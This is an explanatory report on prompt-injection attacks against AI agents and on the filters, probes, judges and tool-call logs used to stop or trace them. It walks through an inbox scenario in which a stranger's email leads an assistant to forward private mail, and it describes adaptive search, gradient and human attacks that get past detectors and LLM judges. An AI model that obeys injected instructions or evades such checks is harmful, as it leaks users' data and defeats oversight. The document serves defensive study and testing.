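# Prompt-injection filters under adaptive attack, and the logging of AI agents' tool calls

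## Prompt injection, agents and the two defences

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. An attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the task that the software's developer or user set. The text can sit in an email, a web page, a shared document, a code comment or anything else the model will read. When language models did little more than answer questions, a successful injection usually meant a bad answer. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, such as one that opens files or one that sends email, so an injected instruction can lead to a real action. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a June 2026 trade conference where Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, argued that the problem has become more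 dangerous as agents gained the ability to act, and that nobody has fixed its root cause.

Two defences that come up often are filters and tool-call logs. A filter is a classifier that inspects text or actions and blocks or flags whatever looks like an injection or its effect. It is meant to stop the attack. A tool-call log is a stored record of what the agent asked its tools to do, and it is mostly useful after an attack.

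### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Engineers make it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows. Other agents work in much the same way.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each accepts, and the user's request. Software converts this prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for fragments of text, and the model produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular arguments. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the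 model produces a final answer, which Bolin notes might take hundreds of tool calls.

The model only produces requests, and the harness carries them out, so the model never accesses a file or a mail server directly. A fixed rule in the harness, such as "never send mail outside the company", therefore holds whatever the model has read. The harness is also the obvious place to log these requests.

The weak point is the step where the harness adds the tool's result to the prompt. This puts the text of an email the agent has just opened in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and the user's request. Codex, for example, labels each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) and gives tool results their own type. But the labels are part of the same input, and the model follows them only to the extent that it has been trained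 to.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database separately from the command so that the database never executes it. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far and that process doesn't distinguish instructions from data. Training a model to favour real instructions helps, as does marking outside text as data, but neither builds the distinction into the underlying technology. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will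 ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The early cases were direct, meaning that the attacker typed the text into the application. For example, a shop might put a chatbot on its website with instructions to discuss only orders, and a visitor might type something that makes the chatbot ignore those instructions or reveal them. Researchers showed both effects on applications that used GPT-3, a model from 2020.

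In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves text for another person's agent to read, without ever using the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They wrote that people had until then assumed that a model's attacker was the person prompting it. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and argued that having a model process text fetched from outside is like running a stranger's program. Although agents were barely in use at the time, the paper describes an attack on a personal assistant that reads email, has access to private data and can send messages, and it raises the possibility of a worm that spreads between such assistants.

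A jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, targets the model's own safety training. The user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its maker trained it to refuse. In a direct injection, the user is also the attacker, but tries to override the developer's instructions for one application. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim.

Simon Willison, the developer who coined "prompt injection", complained in Willison (2024) that people kept using the term to mean jailbreaking. His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, count an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text. Usage is still inconsistent. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP's list of risks and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems,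 both file jailbreaking under prompt injection, and that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. This matters when choosing a filter, because a good score against jailbreaks is weak evidence that the filter will stop malicious instructions in emails.

### How common the attempts are

The best counts of prompt injections come from the public web, which anyone can search. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. At that rate, an agent that read a hundred random pages a day would come across an injected page roughly once every three years. The true rate is probably higher,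 since a search for known phrases misses unusual wording.

Site operators placed about 80% of these injections themselves, often to keep AI crawlers away from their content or to detect bots, so most are not attempts at theft. The injections also seldom work. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise affected pages, the models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials. The 8% rate was for smaller models reading plain text, and it fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

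Google ran a similar search and published the results in April 2026. Its threat-intelligence staff found pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and a small number of mostly crude injections meant to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the growth may be from a very low base.

This evidence reveals little about email, which public crawls don't reach. It is also a poor guide to any one person's risk, because an attacker can write to whichever inbox they like. Evidence on email comes mainly from companies that sell protection for it. Scholten and Filar (2026), writing for the email-security firm Sublime Security, report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections they had been seeing were meant to fool AI security tools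 into passing a malicious message as harmless. Microsoft (2026) names email as the main route its own testers have observed for planting text in an agent's long-term memory. The threat also affects real assistants. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public attack challenge with a simulated email assistant, notes that Microsoft has issued an entry in the public register of software flaws for an indirect injection that arrived by email.

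### The inbox example

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send messages on the user's behalf. The user asks it to summarise the unread mail. One of the unread messages is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to an outside address.

This assistant has the three properties Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A successful attack runs as follows.

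| Step | What happens | Where a filter can act | What goes into the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary, and the harness builds the prompt. | | |
| 2 | The model requests the mail-reading tool. The harness runs it and gets ten emails back. | On the text coming in, before the harness adds the emails to the prompt | The read call and its result |
| 3 | The model processes the emails, the stranger's instruction among them. | | |
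| 4 | The model requests the mail-sending tool, with private messages as the content and the outside address as the recipient. | On the action going out, before the harness runs the call | The send call, its arguments and whether it ran |
| 5 | The model writes a summary, and the user reads it. | | |

The filter at step 2 can judge an email only by its wording, which is difficult because real emails are full of instructions. A colleague might well write "please forward this to the accountant". A filter at step 4 can examine the action itself. If the task is to summarise an inbox, sending private mail to an unknown address is suspicious, whatever the stranger's email said. By then, however, the model has already followed the stranger's instructions, and this filter is the last check before the request reaches the mail server.

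Step 5 may look normal. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built a similar case for a public attack competition. In their version, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message gets the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A successful attack generally had to leave no trace in the assistant's final answer, the part users tend to look at. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models of the 2025 generation, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

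The example raises two questions. The first is how well a filter protects against an attacker who keeps trying. Willison argues that in security a filter which catches 99% of attacks is practically worthless, because the attacker's whole job is to find the remaining 1%. The arithmetic gives this some support. Suppose the filter stops each hostile email with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* emails gets past is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten emails, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred.

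Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chances. A hundred near-copies of one email may all fail together, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Even after an email gets past the filter, the attack works only if the model follows the instruction. "Worthless" therefore seems too strong as a general verdict. A filter that forces an attacker to send five hundred emails at least makes the attacker easier to notice, if someone is tracking the attempts.

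A record of tool calls can still help once the filter has failed. David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. The reasoning is that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls may reveal them early. After a successful attack, the entries from steps 2 and 4 would show which messages left the inbox and preserve the email that carried the instruction.

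A log can't stop an attack by itself; somebody has to read it. Dziemian and colleagues observe that most agent products already display a history of tool calls, but that these histories are too long and complicated for people to check effectively. Keeping logs also creates a privacy risk. In the inbox example, a complete log would contain copies of the private messages that the attacker was after.

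## How filters decide what to block

A filter may return a yes or no, a score, or an edited copy of the text. Filters differ even more in how much input they receive. Some receive only a single email, while others also receive the user's request or the list of actions the agent has taken so far.

### Text classifiers

The most common filter is a small language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) to classify text as harmless or as an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines three open ones: a detector from the security company Protect AI, Meta's PromptGuard, and PIGuard, which came out of university research. The developers of all three started with BERT, an early language model from Google, or one of its descendants, and trained it on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

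When an email comes in, software splits it into tokens and passes them to the classifier, which computes one number for each class. Call them *m* for malicious and *b* for benign. A standard formula turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

score = eᵐ / (eᵐ + eᵇ)

If the score is above the threshold, the harness blocks or flags the email. In the examples on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* developer page, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blatant injection scores 1.000. The model accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the harness must split longer documents into segments and scan each one. Each additional segment makes a false alarm more likely. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless documents that are twenty segments long.

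A classifier can only learn the distinction that its developers put into the labels. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for the larger version, defines text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version of PromptGuard had a separate label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. In the inbox example, a stranger's email that politely asks the assistant to forward some messages doesn't explicitly try to override earlier instructions, so it may fall outside what the classifier is meant to detect.

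Classifiers also learn to rely on certain words as shortcuts. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard* (later renamed *PIGuard*), found that several open classifiers treated words such as "ignore" as near-proof of an attack, and would flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. They trained their own model on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections, then tested it for the same fault by feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any token that the model flagged revealed a bias. They then had another model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those words and added them to the training data.

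Google and Microsoft sell filters as hosted services. The developer's software sends text to the service and gets back a verdict. Neither company has released the model behind its service. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes three settings, which flag text at high confidence only, at medium and above, or at low and above. The developer can have the service block what it flags or just log it. Model Armor inspects each text separately and keeps no conversation history, so it can't take into account, for example, that the user asked only for a summary.

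Microsoft's Prompt Shields has a separate check for documents. Microsoft counts a document as an indirect attack if it contains embedded instructions meant to take control of the system, for example to steal data or commit fraud. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* documents a 2024 preview of the programming interface that returned only yes or no for each document. This is simple to use but gives the developer no threshold to adjust.

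### Thresholds and false alarms

A filter with a lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Google Cloud says the low setting might suit prompt injection, where a missed attack can do serious harm. But to avoid false alarms, it advises developers to start at medium, or at high for its workplace assistant, Gemini Enterprise.

How much the threshold matters depends on where the scores fall. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, note that PromptGuard's scores tend to be below 0.2 or above 0.8. They used a threshold of 0.5, but any other value between 0.2 and 0.8 would give similar results. A developer would have to move the threshold outside that range to change the trade-off much.

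A single measure of overall quality can hide this trade-off. One common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The first PromptGuard had a high AUC, 0.987, but caught only 21.2% of attacks when Meta set the threshold so that 1% of harmless text scored above it. The second version's AUC is only slightly higher, at 0.998, but it catches 97.5% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. These results show why a detection rate should be reported with its false-positive rate. They come from Meta's private set of jailbreaks, so they are weak evidence of how well the models detect instructions in emails.

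Even a 1% false-positive rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent's tools return 1,000,000 results and 100 of them carry an injection. A filter that catches 95% of injections raises 95 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless results, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if *r* is the share of items that carry an injection, *t* the share of injections caught and *f* the false-positive rate, then

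share of alarms that are real = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms in this example to be real. Injections may also be rarer than the example assumes. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight in a million pages on the public web. At that rate, and with the example's original false-positive rate, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

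Published test results often look much better than this because the test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, the classifier caught 99.74% of injections, and 91.59% of the prompts it flagged were injections. Those figures and the overall accuracy of 95.25% imply that about half the test prompts were injections and that the classifier flagged roughly 9% of the harmless ones. If it performed the same way on traffic with one injection in 10,000 items, about one in a thousand flagged items would be an injection.

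How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each alarm. If a person spent a minute reviewing each of the 10,094 alarms, the work would take 168 hours. If the harness just adds a warning to the text before the agent reads it, a false alarm does very little harm.

### Judges, probes and rewriting

Giving the filter more information than the wording of one email can reduce both kinds of error. A developer can instruct a general-purpose language model to decide whether a text contains an injection, and can include the user's request for context. This method, called an LLM judge, needs no training, and the developer can change the judge's behaviour by rewriting the instruction. The reply is usually a verdict in words, so there may be no numerical threshold. *LLMail-Inject* found that its judge detected far more of the collected attacks than Microsoft's text classifier, at a much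 higher cost. But a judge is also a language model reading the attacker's text, so an attacker can address it directly. Most of the injections that Scholten and Filar saw in emails were attempts to do this to security tools.

A probe works from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes text. The version in *LLMail-Inject*, called TaskTracker, tries to detect whether an email has shifted the model onto a different task. Software first gives a model the user's request and records its activations, *a₀*. It then adds the emails and records the activations again, *a₁*. The probe multiplies each number in the difference by a learned weight and adds up the results:

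score = w · (a₁ − a₀) + c

Here *w* is the list of weights and *c* is a constant. The developers find both from examples with and without injections. The calculation takes little compute once the activations are available. The activations don't have to come from the agent's own model. In the challenge, TaskTracker used Microsoft's small Phi models to screen emails bound for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose activations outsiders can't read.

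DataFilter, from Wang and colleagues, rewrites untrusted text rather than blocking it. Given the user's request and the text, it produces a copy with any injections removed, and the agent works from that copy. The filter shouldn't delete every command, because ordinary email contains commands that the agent needs to read, such as the week's to-do items in an example from Wang and colleagues. In the inbox example, the filter would have to remove the stranger's instruction to forward private mail but keep the colleague's "please forward this to the accountant", because a good summary should mention it.

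To teach this distinction, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 19,000 harmless pairs of a request and accompanying text. They kept one copy of each pair unchanged, so the model would learn to leave clean text alone. They made three more copies, each with a different kind of simulated injection, usually at a random place in the text, and trained the model to reproduce the original text without the injection. Early versions sometimes invented an ending for the text after deleting an injection, or repeated the text endlessly. They fixed the invented endings by including texts that stop abruptly, and the repetition by teaching the model a special end marker. Tools often return data in a structured format that one missing bracket can break, so their software takes the structure apart, filters each piece and reassembles the pieces.

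DataFilter has no score or threshold, so a developer can't make it stricter without retraining it or changing its instructions. Its mistakes may also be harder to notice than a classifier's. When a classifier blocks a harmless email, the harness can report it, but if DataFilter deletes a genuine sentence, the agent will keep working from incomplete text unless something compares the filtered text with the original.

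### Secrets and second runs

Some detectors test what the text does to a model. DataSentinel, which Nasr and colleagues describe, gives a detector model a secret code and asks it to repeat the code while ignoring the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the code, something in the text has probably diverted it, and DataSentinel flags the text. Otherwise, it treats the text as safe. The detector model is deliberately easier to divert than the agent it protects. Its developers trained it using one procedure that searched for injections the detector would miss and another that adjusted the detector to catch them.

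*MELON* (2025) runs the agent a second time. The first run is the normal one. In the second, the software replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools, but keeps the results that the tools have already returned. It stores every tool call that the model requests in this second run. An action that the user asked for should then disappear, because the request for it is gone, whereas an action prompted by something in an email should still appear. The software compares the two sets of calls and raises an alarm if

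sim(c, h) > θ

for any call *c* in the normal run and any stored call *h*. Here *sim* measures how alike two calls are, and θ is the threshold.

In the inbox example, the call that sends private messages to the stranger's address would appear in both runs, so MELON would flag it. But if a user tells the assistant to do whatever their manager's email asks, the resulting action may also appear in both runs, and MELON may flag it even though the user wanted it. MELON also takes more compute than a text classifier, because the main model processes the tool results twice. Both detectors depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, which for MELON is the wording of the neutral task.

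### Judging the tool call

MELON compares actions, but it still needs the model to read the hostile text again. Another option is to look only at what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a permission system called auto mode that does this. It replaces most of the prompts that asked users to approve each command, which people had mostly been accepting anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles a tool call:

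1. Fixed rules allow low-risk calls immediately. These include searching files and editing files inside the project folder.
2. Other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which at the time of the post was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own commentary and all tool results.
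3. The classifier first answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the call goes ahead.
4. If it answers yes, the classifier gets the same input again and reasons step by step before making a final decision.
5. If the final decision is to block, the harness returns the refusal to the agent, which can try something safer. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user.

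A separate probe scans the result of each tool call before the agent reads it. If the probe finds something that looks like an injection, the software adds a warning and passes the result on instead of blocking it.

The classifier applies rules about what an action would do, including more than twenty default grounds for blocking, such as sending internal data outside or disabling logs. It also decides whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes some later additions. The classifier now gets information about whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. A new category covers actions it should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside destination.

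The agent can't argue the classifier into approving an action because its commentary is removed. Tool results are also removed, to keep the attacker's text away from the classifier. That text is rarely needed to judge a call. In the inbox example, the call that sends private mail is suspicious by itself. But without tool results, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got its information. If the agent asks to delete a particular job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search result or made it up. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

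The two stages show how a working system trades misses against false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. The second stage can only release calls that the first has flagged, so it cannot reduce misses. With the second stage added, the share of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data that got through rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. On 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the share rose from 6.6% to 17%. Those cases weren't prompt injections, and the 17% is a rough figure because the sample is so small.

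Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% makes a wrong refusal likely over a long task. If an agent makes 200 harmless calls that reach the classifier, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. This is tolerable in auto mode because a wrong refusal usually requires one retry.

### When two layers multiply

If one filter misses 5% of attacks and a second also misses 5%, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. The correct formula is

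P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The second factor is 5% only if the errors are independent, meaning an attack that gets past A is no more likely than any other to get past B. If both filters fail on exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 5% of attacks.

*LLMail-Inject* provides enough data to check this. It reports how several filters performed on 25,323 attacks from the first phase of the challenge, all of which had made the assistant call its email tool. The middle column below shows the product of the separate filters' miss rates, and the right-hand column shows the share of attacks that the combination actually missed.

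| Filters combined | Missed if errors were independent | Missed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and older TaskTracker probe | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Text classifier and newer TaskTracker probe | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Both TaskTracker probes | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Text classifier and both probes | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| All of these and the LLM judge | 0.007% | 0.2% |

Every combination missed more than it would have if the filters' errors were independent. Among the pairs, the two probes were furthest from independence, which makes sense because they use the same method and differ mainly in which Phi model they read. The text classifier and the older probe, which work quite differently, came close to independence. The judge alone missed 0.6%. Adding the other three filters cut its misses by a factor of about three, but the factor would have been nearly ninety if the errors were independent.

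Blocking a message when any one filter flags it increases false alarms. On 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, with the different thresholds used during the challenge, the individual filters had false-positive rates between 0% and 5.7%. Together they flagged 10% of the emails, which the organisers consider too high for real use without further adjustment.

The table probably overstates the value of layers against a determined attacker, since participants aimed many of these attacks at one filter. An attacker who knows about both layers will look for attacks that pass both, however few there are. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got past several detectors combined. There is a little evidence that different kinds of detectors can catch what another misses when the attacker targets only one of them. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), an attack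 designed to evade one detector in the author's own open-source tool reduced that detector's detection rate from 100% to zero, but the full set of detectors caught all 20 of the same inputs.

Anthropic argues that the protection from auto mode's two layers, a probe and a classifier, compounds because the classifier never receives the text that misled the agent. This is a good reason to expect the layers to share fewer errors than two filters that read the same email, but it doesn't make their errors independent. An injection that resembles ordinary work and asks for something close to the user's request could get past both.

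## How defences are tested against attackers who adapt

Many of the detection rates that developers publish come from static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks. Such a list is easy to reuse and lets people compare filters, but it only measures how well a filter handles known attacks, which often resemble its training data. A real attacker whose email fails can write a different one. Nasr and colleagues argue that developers can't count on a filter to generalise from its examples, because attackers look for whatever the examples left out. In their experience, defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break.

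### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers learned this lesson earlier with image classifiers. Around 2013 they showed that altering a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Many teams published defences, some at leading conferences, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, well-known attacks.

Some of those defences closely resemble today's filters. Several teams added a separate detector to catch altered pictures. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten such methods, because an attacker can fool the classifier and its detector at the same time. Other teams trained the classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures, which gave little protection against new alterations. Generating fresh attacks against the classifier throughout its training did help, but only against the kinds of alteration that the training covered.

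Automated attacks are a weaker test of text filters than of image classifiers. Algorithms that needed little compute found attacks on image classifiers far better than people could, but automated attacks on text are slow and unreliable, and skilled people often do better.

### AgentDojo as a test bed

Researchers need to test agents where they can't do real harm, and many use *AgentDojo* (2024), a free framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging service Slack. Each scenario pairs a task from the user with a malicious task from the attacker. The attacker's text is placed where outside content would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, software checks what has changed in the simulated environment, for example whether the agent sent an email the attacker asked for, so nobody has to judge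 success from what the agent wrote. The original release had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases.

AgentDojo includes only static attacks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are developed for a particular model. CAISI tested an agent based on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the workspace tasks and tried them on other workspace tasks. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

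CAISI spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more serious malicious tasks, such as sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. AgentDojo success rates in two papers can come from different tests, because researchers choose different parts of the framework. Nasr and colleagues used 80 cases and left out the bank, which they considered less realistic. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) also used 80 cases in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, but included the bank.

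### What the attacker can see

An adaptive test has to specify what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguish three levels of access to the system under attack. They published their work in October 2025 and again at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The examples in the right-hand column apply the three levels to filters.

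| Access | What the attacker gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full access (white box) | The model's parameters, its internal calculations and its gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output | An open classifier that anyone can download, such as PromptGuard |
| Scores only | The scores for each possible output, for any text the attacker submits | A hosted filter that returns a score with its verdict |
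| Outputs only | The final answer or verdict | A hosted filter that returns only yes or no |

An attacker can have different access to different parts of one product. For example, if a developer puts a downloadable filter in front of a hosted model, the attacker can study the filter in full but see only the model's answers.

Hofer and colleagues also vary how much the attacker knows about the task. In their single-task setting, the attacker knows exactly what the user will ask and what the environment contains. In their universal setting, the attacker prepares one injection for a range of tasks without knowing which the user will choose. The inbox example is closer to the universal setting, since a stranger doesn't know what the user will ask the assistant to do.

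### The loop that adaptive attacks share

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes one or more candidate texts, scores each by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising, and updates the method of producing candidates before starting again. They group the attacks into four forms:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. They need full access or something close to it.
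- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model, which gets a higher reward when its text comes closer to succeeding.
- Search methods keep a pool of candidates and have a language model produce variations on the better ones.
- Human testers write the text themselves, watch what happens and revise it.

Gradient attacks use the most information, but Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable for text, where a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Hofer and colleagues got a similar result on the small open model Qwen3-4B, where their search attack succeeded in about 45% of trials and their gradient attack in 24%. Random changes worked about as well as changes chosen using gradients. These results suggest that keeping a filter's parameters secret offers limited protection, since an attacker can do well without them.

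To test attacks by people, Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The results support testing with both people and search more strongly than they support ranking one above the other.

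### Counting successes

"Attack success rate" can mean at least three things. The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The success rate within *k* attempts is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in *k* tries at a scenario, averaged over the scenarios.

These measures can give very different results for the same test. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, tested Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Fable 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that 9.7% of attempts succeeded, but that 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%) had at least one success. The measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, the per-attempt success rate fell from 0.45% to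 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Neither change was large enough to distinguish from chance.

As with the repeated emails in the inbox example, independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p* give a success rate within *k* attempts of

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Anthropic has published figures for Fable 5 on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan chose from its competitions. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the attacker could make repeated attempts but could not learn from earlier ones. The table compares the published rates with the formula for *p* = 0.6% and with a simple alternative.

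| Attempts | Published rate | Same chance in every scenario | Only 13% of scenarios breakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 6.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes, and rounding can't explain the gap, because even a true single-attempt rate of 0.55% would give predictions of 5.4% and 7.9%. A better explanation is that success is concentrated in some scenarios. Further attempts then add nothing where the attack can't work and little where it has already worked. The right-hand column shows the probability of at least one success in k attempts, 0.13 × (1 − 0.954ᵏ), if each attempt succeeds 4.6% of the time in 13% of the scenarios and never in the rest. Other uneven patterns would also fit, but this one shows that concentration is enough to produce such a gap.

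Results for the next version, Fable 5.1, show that successful attacks are concentrated in certain kinds of work. Within fifteen attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and not at all in other tool use. CAISI found a more extreme case in its AgentDojo tests. It ran attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80%. If every task had had the same 57% chance on each attempt, the rate would have reached practically 100%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards, where the rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. People whose work falls among the weak scenarios therefore face a higher risk than a low average suggests.

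Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three language models attack each other and themselves in 21 scenarios. The attacking model could see how the defending model had responded to earlier attempts. The defending model had no real tools, so software checked its written output instead. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 7.9% to 16.8% of the time within fifteen rounds, depending on the defending model.

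That increase alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything, because fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence of learning. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests when it had a record of its earlier attempts and the responses, but none when it had the same number of attempts and no record. The experiment covered only three scenarios, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

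Mixing up the measures can also make one attack look better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a jailbreak study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method could draw on 392 responses for each harmful request, while the older one had only one. With 392 independent attempts per request, a method that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on about 98% of requests.

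### Where measurements go wrong

An automated attack optimises for its scoring rule, which may not measure what the tester cares about. Nasr and colleagues found this when testing StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. Their attacking model got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repetition, but that score did not measure whether the defence worked. They checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

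Testers often use a language model as the judge of success, and its mistakes can distort the result. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured rate = t·a + f·(1 − a)

When real successes are rare, most of the successes a judge reports are failures it has miscounted. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that recognises every success but also counts 5% of failures as successes will report about 6%. The size of the error can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports 46% for the system where it more often misses successes, and 60% for the one where it more often counts failures as successes.

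Hofer and colleagues compared their judge with AgentDojo's checks. The judge flagged every real success, but only 52% of the successes it flagged against Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29% of those against GPT-5. These errors didn't inflate the published rates, which come from AgentDojo's checks. But the judge also guided the search, so the search spent effort on attacks that had failed, and might have found more attacks with a better judge.

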